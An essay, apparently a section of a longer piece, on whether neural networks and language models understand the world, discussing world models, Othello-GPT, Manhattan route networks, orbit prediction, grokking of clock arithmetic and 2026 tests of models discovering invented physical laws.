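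A simple calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose a fact appears in one of 1,000 sentences. A model learns all the frequencies exactly and writes 1,000 new sentences, which become the training data for the next model. The chance that the fact is missing from the new set is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. After five rounds it is about 73%, and once the fact is gone, nothing in the process can bring it back. Common facts last much longer, so the text can still look normal while rare facts disappear.

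On the chain-of-use theory, copying does less harm to reference. If the word "Napoleon" still appears after the fifth round of copying, it still refers to Napoleon, just as it does after two centuries of books about other books. But copying does destroy information about Napoleon, which matters more to understanding than the ability to refer to him.

Developers can limit the damage by mixing in human text or by checking what the models write. If a model writes a million programs and a computer runs them all, the programs that pass carry information about what works, even though no person wrote them. But unchecked essays about Napoleon, however many the model writes, add no information about him beyond what was already in its training text.

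## World models: does the system represent how things are and how they change?

A system can be connected to the right things and still represent them poorly. A visitor to New York can think about the real Broadway and the real Central Park without knowing how to get from one to the other. On a model-based account, understanding Manhattan also requires an internal representation of how its parts fit together, which AI researchers usually call a world model.

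*From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) describes world models as representations of real things and processes that preserve their structure. Chen and colleagues quote the published version's wording, "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representations". Under this description, a world model must preserve the structure of what it represents and affect what the system does.

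Preserving structure means that relations inside the system match relations outside it. A metro map preserves the order of the stations and the places where lines cross, but not the distances. If the target changes over time, the changes have to match too. If the system represents a situation s as r(s), and an event turns s into s′, the system's update for that event should turn r(s) into r(s′). For example, when a train moves one stop down the line, its marker on a controller's screen should move one stop down the map.

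Systems that meet only one of the conditions are easy to find. Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a network that sorted photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. In its training photographs, the malignant lesions more often had a ruler beside them, and the network came to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. An internal state that responds to rulers affects the diagnosis but preserves nothing about the lesion. Conversely, an accurate street map that a driver never opens preserves the structure of the city but doesn't affect where the driver goes. Chen and colleagues ask whether the second condition indirectly introduces an ability-based requirement. It does so only slightly, because a representation can affect what a system does without making it successful.

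Many people use "world model" more loosely for anything that predicts well. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, it means a program that predicts what happens next from the current situation and an action. LOOK-UP, the table of falls, would nearly count as a world model for the times it lists, so we can't use the loose sense to explain what is wrong with it.

Computer scientist Jacob Andreas proposed a more useful way to compare models, which Mitchell reports, based on the questions each one can answer. A look-up table answers only the questions in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, can show that too. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. Experiments with planetary orbits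 have shown that correct predictions alone often don't reveal which of these kinds of model a network contains.

Early AI researchers built their world models by hand. SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s, used a model of toy blocks to answer questions such as whether a pyramid could support a block, as Quanta Magazine recounts. Such models did not work in realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, saying that "the world is its own best model". Neural networks revived the idea. Developers don't write a world model into a language model, so researchers have to look for any model that it formed during training.

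### Reading a network's activity and changing it

The researchers' main tool is the probe. For a board game, a probe takes the network's internal activity after a series of moves, which is a list of several hundred numbers, and predicts what is on a particular square. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates separate scores for "black", "white" and "empty" by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. Its prediction is the option with the highest score. Software adjusts the weights using positions where the answer is known, and the researchers then test the probe on new positions.

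A successful probe shows that the network's activity contains the information, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, a passer-by can tell from a car's warm bonnet that somebody drove it recently, but the warmth doesn't make the car move.

Mitchell explains a further problem with powerful probes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. The moves of a game determine the position on the board, so if a network kept only a compressed copy of the moves, a powerful enough probe could work out the position from them. Researchers would then wrongly credit the network with working it out. They can guard against this by using simple probes and running the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. The untrained copy's activity also depends on the moves, so a probe may succeed there even though the network has learned nothing.

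To test whether the network uses the information, researchers alter the activity until the probe decodes a different position, let the network finish its computation, and check whether the output fits the new position. If it does, that is evidence that the encoded position helps produce the output and is not just a by-product of the computation.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

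Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a string of square names, such as E3, D3, C5, and the network's only task was to predict the next one. The data included no description of a board, colours or rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization doesn't explain this, because another copy, trained without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on games it had never encountered.

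At first, linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. Probes with one extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

The researchers then edited the board represented in the network. They picked a disc, adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe's output changed to the other colour, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal moves it included. Its predictions from before the edit would have averaged 2.68. On boards that no legal game can reach, the edits cut the average from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have supplied the right moves for those boards, so this is strong evidence that the network computes its moves from the represented board.

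Mitchell was unimpressed by the original paper because its successful probes were powerful ones. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then showed that linear probes work if they look for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Suppose a unit's activity is +1 for a disc that belongs to the current player and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. On Black's turn, +1 means black, and on White's turn it means white. A linear probe can't read colour from this unit because it computes a fixed weighted sum, and it would have to reverse its reading after every move.

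This discovery also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues replaced the activity x with x + αp, where p is the probe's direction for, say, "mine", and α sets the size of the change. One addition at each layer worked as well as the earlier step-by-step method, with an average of 0.10 errors. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed.

From about the middle of the game, however, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer of Othello-GPT than the full board does. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut that doesn't use the full board may be enough to find them. Editing the internal board still changes late moves in the right way, which suggests that the network uses the shortcut and the board in parallel.

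It is also unclear how the network works out the board. Mitchell describes a 2024 project by students in a training programme that Nanda had set up. They found units that seemed to follow very local rules. One such rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied. These rules are sometimes wrong and sometimes conflict, but enough of them together nearly always give the right board. Mitchell compares them to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets' positions, and doubts that they would adapt easily to a ten-by-ten board.

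Othello-GPT has a world model of the board by the two conditions, because it represents who owns each square and that representation affects its moves. The students' finding is about how the network updates its representation of the board, and neither condition requires an elegant method. But the full published definition also requires "algorithmically efficient forms", and a large collection of local rules may well not meet that requirement.

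Yildirim and Paul also question whether the finding extends to ordinary language. Othello is a tiny world that the training games covered densely, and every square has its own token. Ordinary text has no fixed name for each object and leaves most of a situation unsaid, so it gives a network much less information about the situation.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. One network trained on the shortest routes between real taxi pickup and drop-off points, and another on random wandering. On new journeys, nearly every turn the networks proposed was legal, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

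A network that never accepted an illegal turn or rejected a legal one, after any route, would have the map exactly right. But a network can get almost every turn right and still have a map that is far from accurate. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and is played until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random keeps no record of the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

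They therefore tested whether the network could do two things that any coherent map makes possible. If two taxis reach the same corner by different streets and are heading for the same hotel, any series of turns open to one is open to the other, so the network should *merge* the two situations by accepting the same continuations for both. If the taxis are at different corners, some series of turns will work for only one of them, and the network should *separate* the situations by accepting those turns only for that taxi. Let L(a) be the set of continuations that the network accepts after route a. L(a) should equal L(b) if routes a and b lead to the same situation, and otherwise the two sets should differ in the continuations that are possible after only one of the routes.

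| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random wandering |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Merges identical situations | 10% | 50% |
| Separates different situations | 20% | 100% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each step | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance of a detour at each step | 8% | 100% |
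| Valid routes, 50% chance of a detour at each step | 0% | 97% |

The researchers created detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones. The shortest routes in the training data averaged roughly 40 steps, so a 1% chance of a detour at each step would put at least one in about a third of journeys. About a third of journeys failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a journey fail. This network had trained only on journeys without wrong turns.

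Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that best fitted a network's directions. Some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others would need flyovers. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, Vafa says that the network effectively draws a new map of Manhattan each time it makes a turn. To test whether occasional errors could explain the map's faults, the researchers added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the network's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

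The impossible map in the paper's main text comes from the network trained on random wandering, which handled detours very well, though people often retell the results as if that same network broke down at detours. An incoherent map therefore doesn't always lead to failure on a related task. The merging test is also strict, because the researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes and counted a single mismatch as a failure. When they looked only one turn ahead, the random-wandering network merged situations perfectly.

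The researchers ran the same tests on Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games passed, with a merging score of 98%. A version trained on about 110,000 championship games scored 0% and usually failed when they forced unexpected moves on it, although a probe could read much of the board from its activity. Expert games contain few bad moves, just as shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so both kinds of data are less varied. In both experiments, the network trained on more data, with more variety, learned the better model.

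### Larger language models

A single-purpose network is very different from a chatbot. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with accuracies of up to 99%, and represented it in very similar ways. The original finding therefore extends beyond one small network, but the evidence still comes from models trained on Othello.

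Vafa and colleagues tried their merging test on GPT-4 with puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled the seating. The researchers then gave it pairs of clue sets that left the same arrangements open, and asked whether further statements could be true. GPT-4 gave the same verdict for both sets on every statement in only 21% of cases. That figure makes GPT-4 look worse than it was, because a model that judged each statement correctly 84% of the time, with random errors, would give matching verdicts on five statements in a row about 21% of the time.

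Yildirim and Paul found a similar failure in plain English. They asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it chose the ball on the box every time, as they would. When they asked about a sphere and a cube, it usually gave the opposite answer. A system that used a model of how objects balance would answer both questions the same way. They call what GPT-4 showed "instrumental knowledge", which consists of abilities, and contrast it with "worldly knowledge", which comes from using a world model. Both experiments used GPT-4, so they are a poor guide to current systems, but any chatbot can be tested by asking about one situation in different words.

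Robertson and Wolff, in *LLMs have "mental" models*, adapted tests that psychologists use on people. They asked language models how much a system of pulleys multiplies the force of a pull. Some of the pulleys were irrelevant to the answer. They conclude from the answers that the language models contain latent world models, but answers can't directly show what a model represents internally.

Sceptics' best argument is that the world is far more complex than a game board. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus complains that nobody can point to the place in a language model that stores everything it has on a particular person. Othello-GPT shows that a network can develop a definite structure that nobody built in, since Nanda and colleagues can point to the direction that represents each square. But a person's life is much harder to represent than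 a square with three possible states.

In February 2025, Mitchell judged that there was still no strong evidence for abstract world models in language models. The ARC-AGI-3 results of late 2026 make that judgement look dated. To master an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, a model must predict the effects of its moves quite well, and rules specific to older games would not help it much. But we can't tell from the scores how the model represents the game.

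Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They also prove that an outsider can extract this model from the agent's choices, much as one could work out a gambler's estimates from their bets. For example, if an agent would rather aim for "the door opens on at least six of ten tries" than for "it opens on at most five", it is acting as if each try has a better than even chance of opening the door.

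The theorem also limits the error in the extracted model:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P is the true probability that an action has a given result, and P̂ is the extracted estimate of it. n is the number of steps in a goal, and δ is how far the agent falls short of the best possible success rate. For a perfect agent (δ = 0) and an even chance (P = 0.5), the estimate is off by at most 0.1 when goals have 51 steps, and by at most 0.05 when they have 201. Agents that pursue longer goals must therefore have better models.

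The proof uses only the agent's choices, so it would apply equally to a gigantic table, similar to Block's machine, that listed the best action for every goal and situation. The theorem therefore establishes that general agents have world models in the loose sense, which doesn't distinguish EQUATION from LOOK-UP. *When do neural networks learn world models? (2025)* addresses what happens inside networks, and proves that those trained on many tasks can recover the hidden factors behind their data if they also favour functions that are simple in a certain mathematical sense. This result doesn't show whether the training of commercial language models meets such conditions.

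### Using a map and making one

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, took Othello-GPT as compelling evidence that language models have world models. In *Does AI Understand the World?* (2023), he felt comfortable saying that they understand the world to some extent. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, asks how much that conclusion covers if a system does have a good world model and uses it.

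Wu imagines two systems with the same correct map of six places. Both use the same search procedure, which finds the shortest route between any two places, including routes nobody has asked about before. Both then receive reports about a different environment, in which the same six places are connected differently. The reports state whether a passage connects each of the 15 pairs of places. One system makes a new map from the reports, while the other ignores them and keeps its old map. The two systems would still give identical answers to any question about the first map, so using a map perfectly doesn't imply being able to make one.

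A further example separates two ways of learning. A system might learn any new rule that someone states in full, such as "it belongs if it has a trigger or a gate, and also a charge", and apply it correctly to every case. The same system might be unable to find the rule from labelled examples, even when the examples rule out every alternative. Wu sorts the possibilities into five rows, which in simplified form are:

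| What the evidence shows | What it justifies crediting | What needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system tracks something through changes in how it appears | Recognising that thing | Learning to pick out new things |
| It applies a map or rule by a method that researchers have good reason to trust | Answering new questions within the method's range | Finding the rule or making the map |
| It repeatedly learns from full descriptions | Learning by being told | Learning from examples |
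| It repeatedly learns from sufficient examples | Learning from examples of that kind | Choosing what to investigate |
| It keeps and reuses what it has learned after a break | Remembering under those conditions | Remembering for longer or more widely |

Othello-GPT belongs in the second row. The training process produced a representation of the board from moves alone, but the finished network, with its parameters frozen, has not been shown to be able to work out the rules of another game. Wu doesn't think a borrowed map is worth less. Most people learned the layout of the world from an atlas, without surveying any of it, and they can still plan journeys that the atlas's makers never thought of.

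The argument is sound but modest. Wu designed the second system to fail, so it shows only that being able to use a world model doesn't guarantee being able to make one. Wu accepts this, and agrees that Ng never claimed Othello-GPT could discover new games. A larger limitation is that the part of the second row that credits a system with abilities is hard to apply. Wu's map user runs a provably correct search procedure, which justifies trusting it on untested routes. Researchers rarely have a comparable guarantee for a large network. The taxi network trained on shortest routes made nearly perfect turns, and a probe could usually identify its location, but it would have been wrong to credit it with coping with a closed road.

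Judged by the table, the leading models deserve considerable credit for their results on ARC-AGI-3. Players have to discover the rules by trying moves, so high scores are evidence that a model can choose what to investigate as well as learn from examples. The results also fit the table's last row. GPT-6 Astra did much better when the setup preserved its reasoning, so what it remembers depends heavily on the software around it.

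### How good does the map have to be?

People's mental maps are also wrong in places. In 1978 the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe reported that people tend to place Reno, Nevada, east of San Diego, California, presumably because they reason that Nevada is east of California. Reno is actually west of San Diego. In 1980 Edward Sadalla and colleagues found that people judged an ordinary building to be closer to a landmark than the landmark was to the building. No map can contain both distances, so this is an incoherence like the taxi network's, not just an inaccuracy. A standard that required perfect coherence would imply that hardly anyone understands their own town.

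Mental maps also leave out a great deal. Yildirim and Paul argue that a coarse model is good enough for most purposes, and that people adjust the detail to the task. Nobody needs to follow every drop of a spilt drink to see whether it will run left or right. In a study they cite, people planning a route through a maze seemed to keep only some of the walls in mind. But leaving a street off a map does less harm than inventing one, because a missing street may make a driver's route longer, while an invented one may produce a route that runs through a building.

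The comparison with people is unfair to the taxi network in one respect, because the network had only a list of turns. A driver who loses track can look at a street sign or draw on knowledge of other cities. The University of Freiburg describes how people use their general models of familiar cities to find their way around a foreign one. A person reciting 40 turns from memory, while a stranger changed some of them at random, would probably get lost too.

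How accurate a world model must be therefore depends on the target of understanding. If the target is the shortest route between two corners when every street is open, the network trained on shortest routes can reasonably be said to understand it. To understand the street plan of Manhattan, the network would also have to handle closed roads, and it can't. Errors count against understanding only when they lead to wrong answers to what-if questions about the target, so a system can understand the target even if its model is badly wrong about everything else.

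Coherence also matters because, as *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* points out, reasoning well requires knowing which model to use when. Travellers can use a flat map for a walk and a globe for a long flight, even though the two give different distances, because they can tell which suits the journey. GPT-4's answers about balancing objects changed when "ball" became "sphere", which has no bearing on the physics. Users can allow for a consistent error, such as always putting Reno on the wrong side of San Diego, once they have found it. But if a system's answer depends on the wording, getting it right once is little reason to trust it the next time.

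## From prediction to explanation: when a model has found the principle

A system can have an accurate world model of the Moon's orbit and another of falling apples without connecting the two. An apple falls 4.9 metres in its first second. The Moon also falls, in the sense that its path curves about 1.4 millimetres away from a straight line each second. It is 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple, and 4.9 metres divided by 60² is 1.4 millimetres. Isaac Newton saw that one rule, a pull that weakens with the square of the distance, gives both numbers. Explanatory understanding means grasping, as Newton did, the few principles from which many facts follow.

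The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1981 that science explains by unifying, which means deriving many different conclusions from the same few patterns of argument. Daniel Wilkenfeld later described understanding as compression. On his account, you understand something better than I do if you can get more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. EQUATION, the program that computes falls from d = ½gt², does better than LOOK-UP's table by this standard. Newton's law of gravitation does better still, because it also gives g for any planet from its mass and radius.

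A short description is valuable for how much it lets someone work out, including things nobody had in mind when they wrote it. Shortness alone isn't enough. A zip file is much shorter than the novel it encodes, and software can recover every word from it, but the file itself is no help with a question about the plot.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Early in the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed very accurate predictions. Newton's laws later explained the ellipses. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a neural network that predicts orbits, as Kepler did, also learns something like Newton's laws. A foundation model is a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Part of the appeal of these models is the hope that learning to predict will uncover deeper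 structure.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

To find out what the network's predictions were based on, the researchers tested how it learned something new. A physicist who knows the force on a planet at a few points can work out the rest, because gravity depends only on the masses and the distance. A network that had organised what it learned around masses and distances should also need only a few examples. The researchers fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) on the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system, but its predictions of the force at the other points were poor.

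They then fine-tuned the network on forces from thousands of other systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. From five samples of the network's predictions, the software produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which makes gravity independent of distance. When the researchers gave a simple comparison program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times.

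The five formulas are weaker evidence against the network than they seem. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so if the network's errors followed no simple pattern, different samples would produce unrelated, meaningless formulas. The network need not contain five laws of gravity, and Vafa and colleagues claim only that it behaves as if it did.

The comparison program passed the test even though it was close to a look-up table, estimating each force from the two most similar cases it had seen. A system could therefore pass without containing the law, because the test detects only whether it relies on the right quantities. The network's failure is still good evidence that it had not organised orbits around masses and distances.

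A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, and the network received only positions, so the test was arguably unfair. The researchers partly allowed for this by supplying two true forces from each test system. They also trained a version on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and it failed too.

The experiment concerns one fairly small network trained only on positions, so it doesn't show what a larger or differently trained model would learn. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three 2025 language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions with ten unexplained "outcomes", which were really forces, and had to fill in hundreds more. In the example prompt, the square of the distance from the Sun falls from 728 to 657, so anyone who guessed that the outcomes were gravitational forces could infer that the last one is 728/657, or about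 1.11, times the first. The models mostly did badly. All three could presumably recite Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognize that it applied.

### When ellipses are good enough

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the earlier team had encoded positions. That team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting vector, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. It learned this only roughly, and applying an inverse-square law requires accurate distances. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers for the coordinates and added noise in training to stop small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the network was given.

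For short time steps, Newton's laws need only two positions:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The acceleration comes from the Sun's pull at the current position. Computing the pull therefore helps a network that is given two positions, while one given a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. The probe results roughly matched this pattern. The scores below show how well a probe could read each quantity from the network's activity, where 1 is perfect.

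| Past positions the network sees | Force | Shape of the ellipse | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

The network that predicted better relied more on ellipses. The simulated planets didn't pull on one another, so their orbits were perfect ellipses and Newton's law could not have improved the predictions. In the real solar system, Uranus strayed from its expected path, and astronomers used Newton's law to work out where an unseen planet must be, which they could not have done with ellipses alone. They found Neptune there in 1846.

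Liu and colleagues showed that a transformer can learn to compute gravity, but not that it could discover gravity. They chose to give the network two positions because they knew the form of Newton's equation, and they knew which quantity to probe for. Every simulated planet also orbited the same sun, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on the sun's mass. They also didn't test whether the network's predictions depended on its internal representation of the force by editing that representation, as researchers did with Othello-GPT's representation of the board.

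### A network that learned clock arithmetic

The clearest case of a network finding a principle involves a much simpler task, addition on a clock. On an ordinary clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because the hours start again after 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on sums of this kind, using a clock with 113 positions, so that 55 + 71 = 13 (126 minus 113). They gave it some of the 12,769 possible sums, with no explanation of the rule. Beckmann and Queloz describe the result in detail.

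At first the model memorised the training sums. It soon got all of them right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums shot up to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

By then the network was treating numbers as angles on a circle and adding them with two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

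sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

On an ordinary clock each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. The cosine of the sum is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The angle with that cosine and sine is 60°, or 2 o'clock. Subtracting 12 is unnecessary because 420° and 60° point in the same direction.

With 113 positions on a circle, neighbouring numbers are only 3.2° apart, so the right answer is hard to pick out. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from the sum. For 55 + 71, the correct answer, 13, scores 1, but 12 and 14 both score 0.998. To widen the gap, the network adds up scores from five circles, each with a different step between consecutive numbers. On a circle where the step was 40 times as large, for example, 12 and 14 would score −0.61. Other wrong answers score well on a circle with large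 steps, but they score worse on the rest, so 13 has the highest total.

The network moved from memorising sums to using the circle method because its training penalised large parameters as well as wrong answers, and the circle method needs smaller ones. By disabling parts of the network at different stages of training, the researchers found that this method took shape before the jump in test accuracy, which came as the penalty removed the memorised sums. Test scores alone would therefore date the network's discovery of the method too late.

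This is compression in Wilkenfeld's sense, and it also meets Kitcher's standard, since one procedure yields every sum. But the procedure's scope is tiny. The network couldn't compute 55 + 71 on a clock with 100 positions, because training fixed the number 113 in its parameters, much as EQUATION has 9.8 built in.

The method a network learns also depends on how training goes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different settings have led networks to learn different mechanisms for the same task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the circles to a kind of lottery, in which the random starting parameters give some circles an early advantage. Together with the orbit experiments, this suggests that a network tends to find a principle when its training penalizes the alternatives more, not simply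 because the principle exists.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as seeing connections and divide it into three tiers.

Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. For example, researchers found that Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had a pattern of activity for the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern appeared in response to photographs of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

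State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts. In parts of each layer, activity representing one concept sets off activity representing another. For example, activity for the bridge sets off activity for "in San Francisco". Experiments that interfere with these parts confirm that they are mainly responsible for recalling facts. For facts that change, Beckmann and Queloz cite Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

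Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule, and the clock network is their best evidence for it. Only this tier amounts to explanatory understanding. A model can link the Golden Gate Bridge to San Francisco without understanding why anyone built it there, just as a child can know that faulty wiring caused a fire without understanding how.

Large language models are much messier than the clock network. Beckmann and Queloz call them a "motley mix", in which general methods run alongside memorised answers and rules of thumb. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 used one pathway that estimated the answer at about 92 and others that worked out its final digits.

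This example is less of a problem than it sounds, because combining rough size with the last digit is a general way to add, even if no school teaches it. If the estimate is within five of the right answer, the sum lies between 87 and 97, and only 95 ends in 5. Cases in which a shortcut overrides a sound method are more serious. Researchers found a mechanism in language models that follows the logical form of an argument, but the models were still less likely to accept a valid argument with silly premises, such as "all apples are vegetations", because other mechanisms that respond to how plausible the content is outweighed the logical one.

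People also use shortcuts and are swayed by silly premises. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can override their shortcuts and look for fewer, deeper principles, which is true of people at their best. The mechanisms Beckmann and Queloz describe come from models of 2025 or earlier and mostly concern how a model produces its next few words, so we can learn little from them about whether a model that reasons at length can catch its own shortcuts. But they do show that, besides finding a sound method inside a model, we need to know when the model relies on it.

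### Dominoes, proofs and Bohr's atom

Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that a system could track every state of a thing correctly and still not understand why the thing behaves as it does. They object to treating a world model as all there is to understanding, but they don't claim that machines can't understand.

Their first case comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after falling. To find out whether 641 is prime, you line up 641 dominoes as the input and knock over the first. Chains of falling dominoes then test possible divisors. A particular row would fall if one of them divided 641, but it never does. In a system that tracks each domino, the only available explanation is that the neighbouring dominoes didn't fall either, but the better explanation is that 641 is prime.

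The domino-tracker could still answer what-if questions. If you asked about 642, it could run the whole cascade again and correctly predict that the row would fall. Someone who grasps the principle only has to notice that 642 is even, and the same reasoning works for a computer made of silicon or water pipes. Kitcher's account would lead us to expect this difference, since a single fact about numbers covers every such machine.

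The second case is mathematical proof. Henri Poincaré observed that most mathematicians want to know why the steps of a proof come in the order they do, as well as whether each is valid. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds 1. For 2, 3 and 5 this gives 31. None of the listed primes divides the result, because each leaves a remainder of 1, so some prime must be missing from the list. A checker can confirm every step without understanding why 1 is added. Someone who does understand will realise that subtracting 1 works too (29 for the same list), and that adding 2 doesn't, since 32 is even.

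Gupta and Pruthi's more striking example is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime that is one more than a multiple of 4 is the sum of two squares. The proof uses all the ways to write the prime as x² + 4yz in positive whole numbers. For 13 there are three, with (x, y, z) equal to (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) or (3, 1, 1). An ingenious pairing of the solutions shows that their number is always odd. Swapping y and z also pairs them up, and because their number is odd, at least one must be left over with y = z. For 13 it is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 2². Many mathematicians can easily verify the proof but have no idea how anyone would think of the first pairing. The philosopher Jeremy Avigad lists abilities they would need to understand it, such as picking out the key step, explaining why it is natural and outlining the strategy.

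The last case is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits and give off light when they jump inwards. A simulation could reproduce the jumps. But the philosopher Karl Popper held that nobody understands the theory without knowing the problem it was meant to solve, which was that heated gases emit light only at particular frequencies. This case seems weaker because Popper was describing what it takes to understand Bohr's theory rather than the atom itself. A chemist might understand hydrogen quite well without knowing what puzzled physicists in 1913.

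The best reply is that a world model can include abstract states, such as "641 is prime", alongside the positions of the dominoes. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if we can add any state we like, no failure could count against the world-model view, and we would be putting the understanding into the states by hand.

That complaint doesn't apply to researchers who look for a particular state inside a particular network, because they might not find it. It would be fair against a philosopher who added states whenever the theory got into trouble. Nanda and colleagues found angles on a circle, which are abstract, by examining the clock network and disabling parts of it. In principle, researchers could look for primality in the same way. The reply works less well for proofs, since it is hard to say what state would amount to seeing that a step is natural. Avigad's list consists of abilities, and the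 obvious way to test for them is to question the system.

### Finding the laws of invented worlds

Language models are trained on a great deal of physics text, so a correct explanation from one may be recalled from its training data. Several teams therefore tested models in 2026 on worlds with made-up laws.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 22 simulated worlds with features such as hidden particles or forces that change over time. A model could release particles, watch them move and revise its ideas. It then had to submit a program that predicted new motions and a written explanation. Another language model marked the explanation against a human-written guide. Claude Opus 4.7 did best overall, passing half of the worlds at least once in five attempts.

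The researchers conclude that better predictions don't always come with better explanations, because GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions while Claude gave the best explanations. But Claude scored 0.61 out of 1 for explanation and GPT-5.5 scored 0.59, a difference too small to be strong evidence. Their better evidence is that GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving with more experiments after its explanations had stopped improving. They suspect that it settled on a law early and then adjusted the numbers in that law.

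Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, found a different sort of partial success. In one invented world, the same two models and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong by slipping back into ordinary physics. None of the 15 attempts at this world passed. A simpler world in the study, where force equals mass times *velocity*, shows how an answer can have the right direction but the wrong size. A constant force there produces a constant speed, so doubling the time doubles the distance, but someone who slipped back into Newton's physics would say that the distance quadruples.

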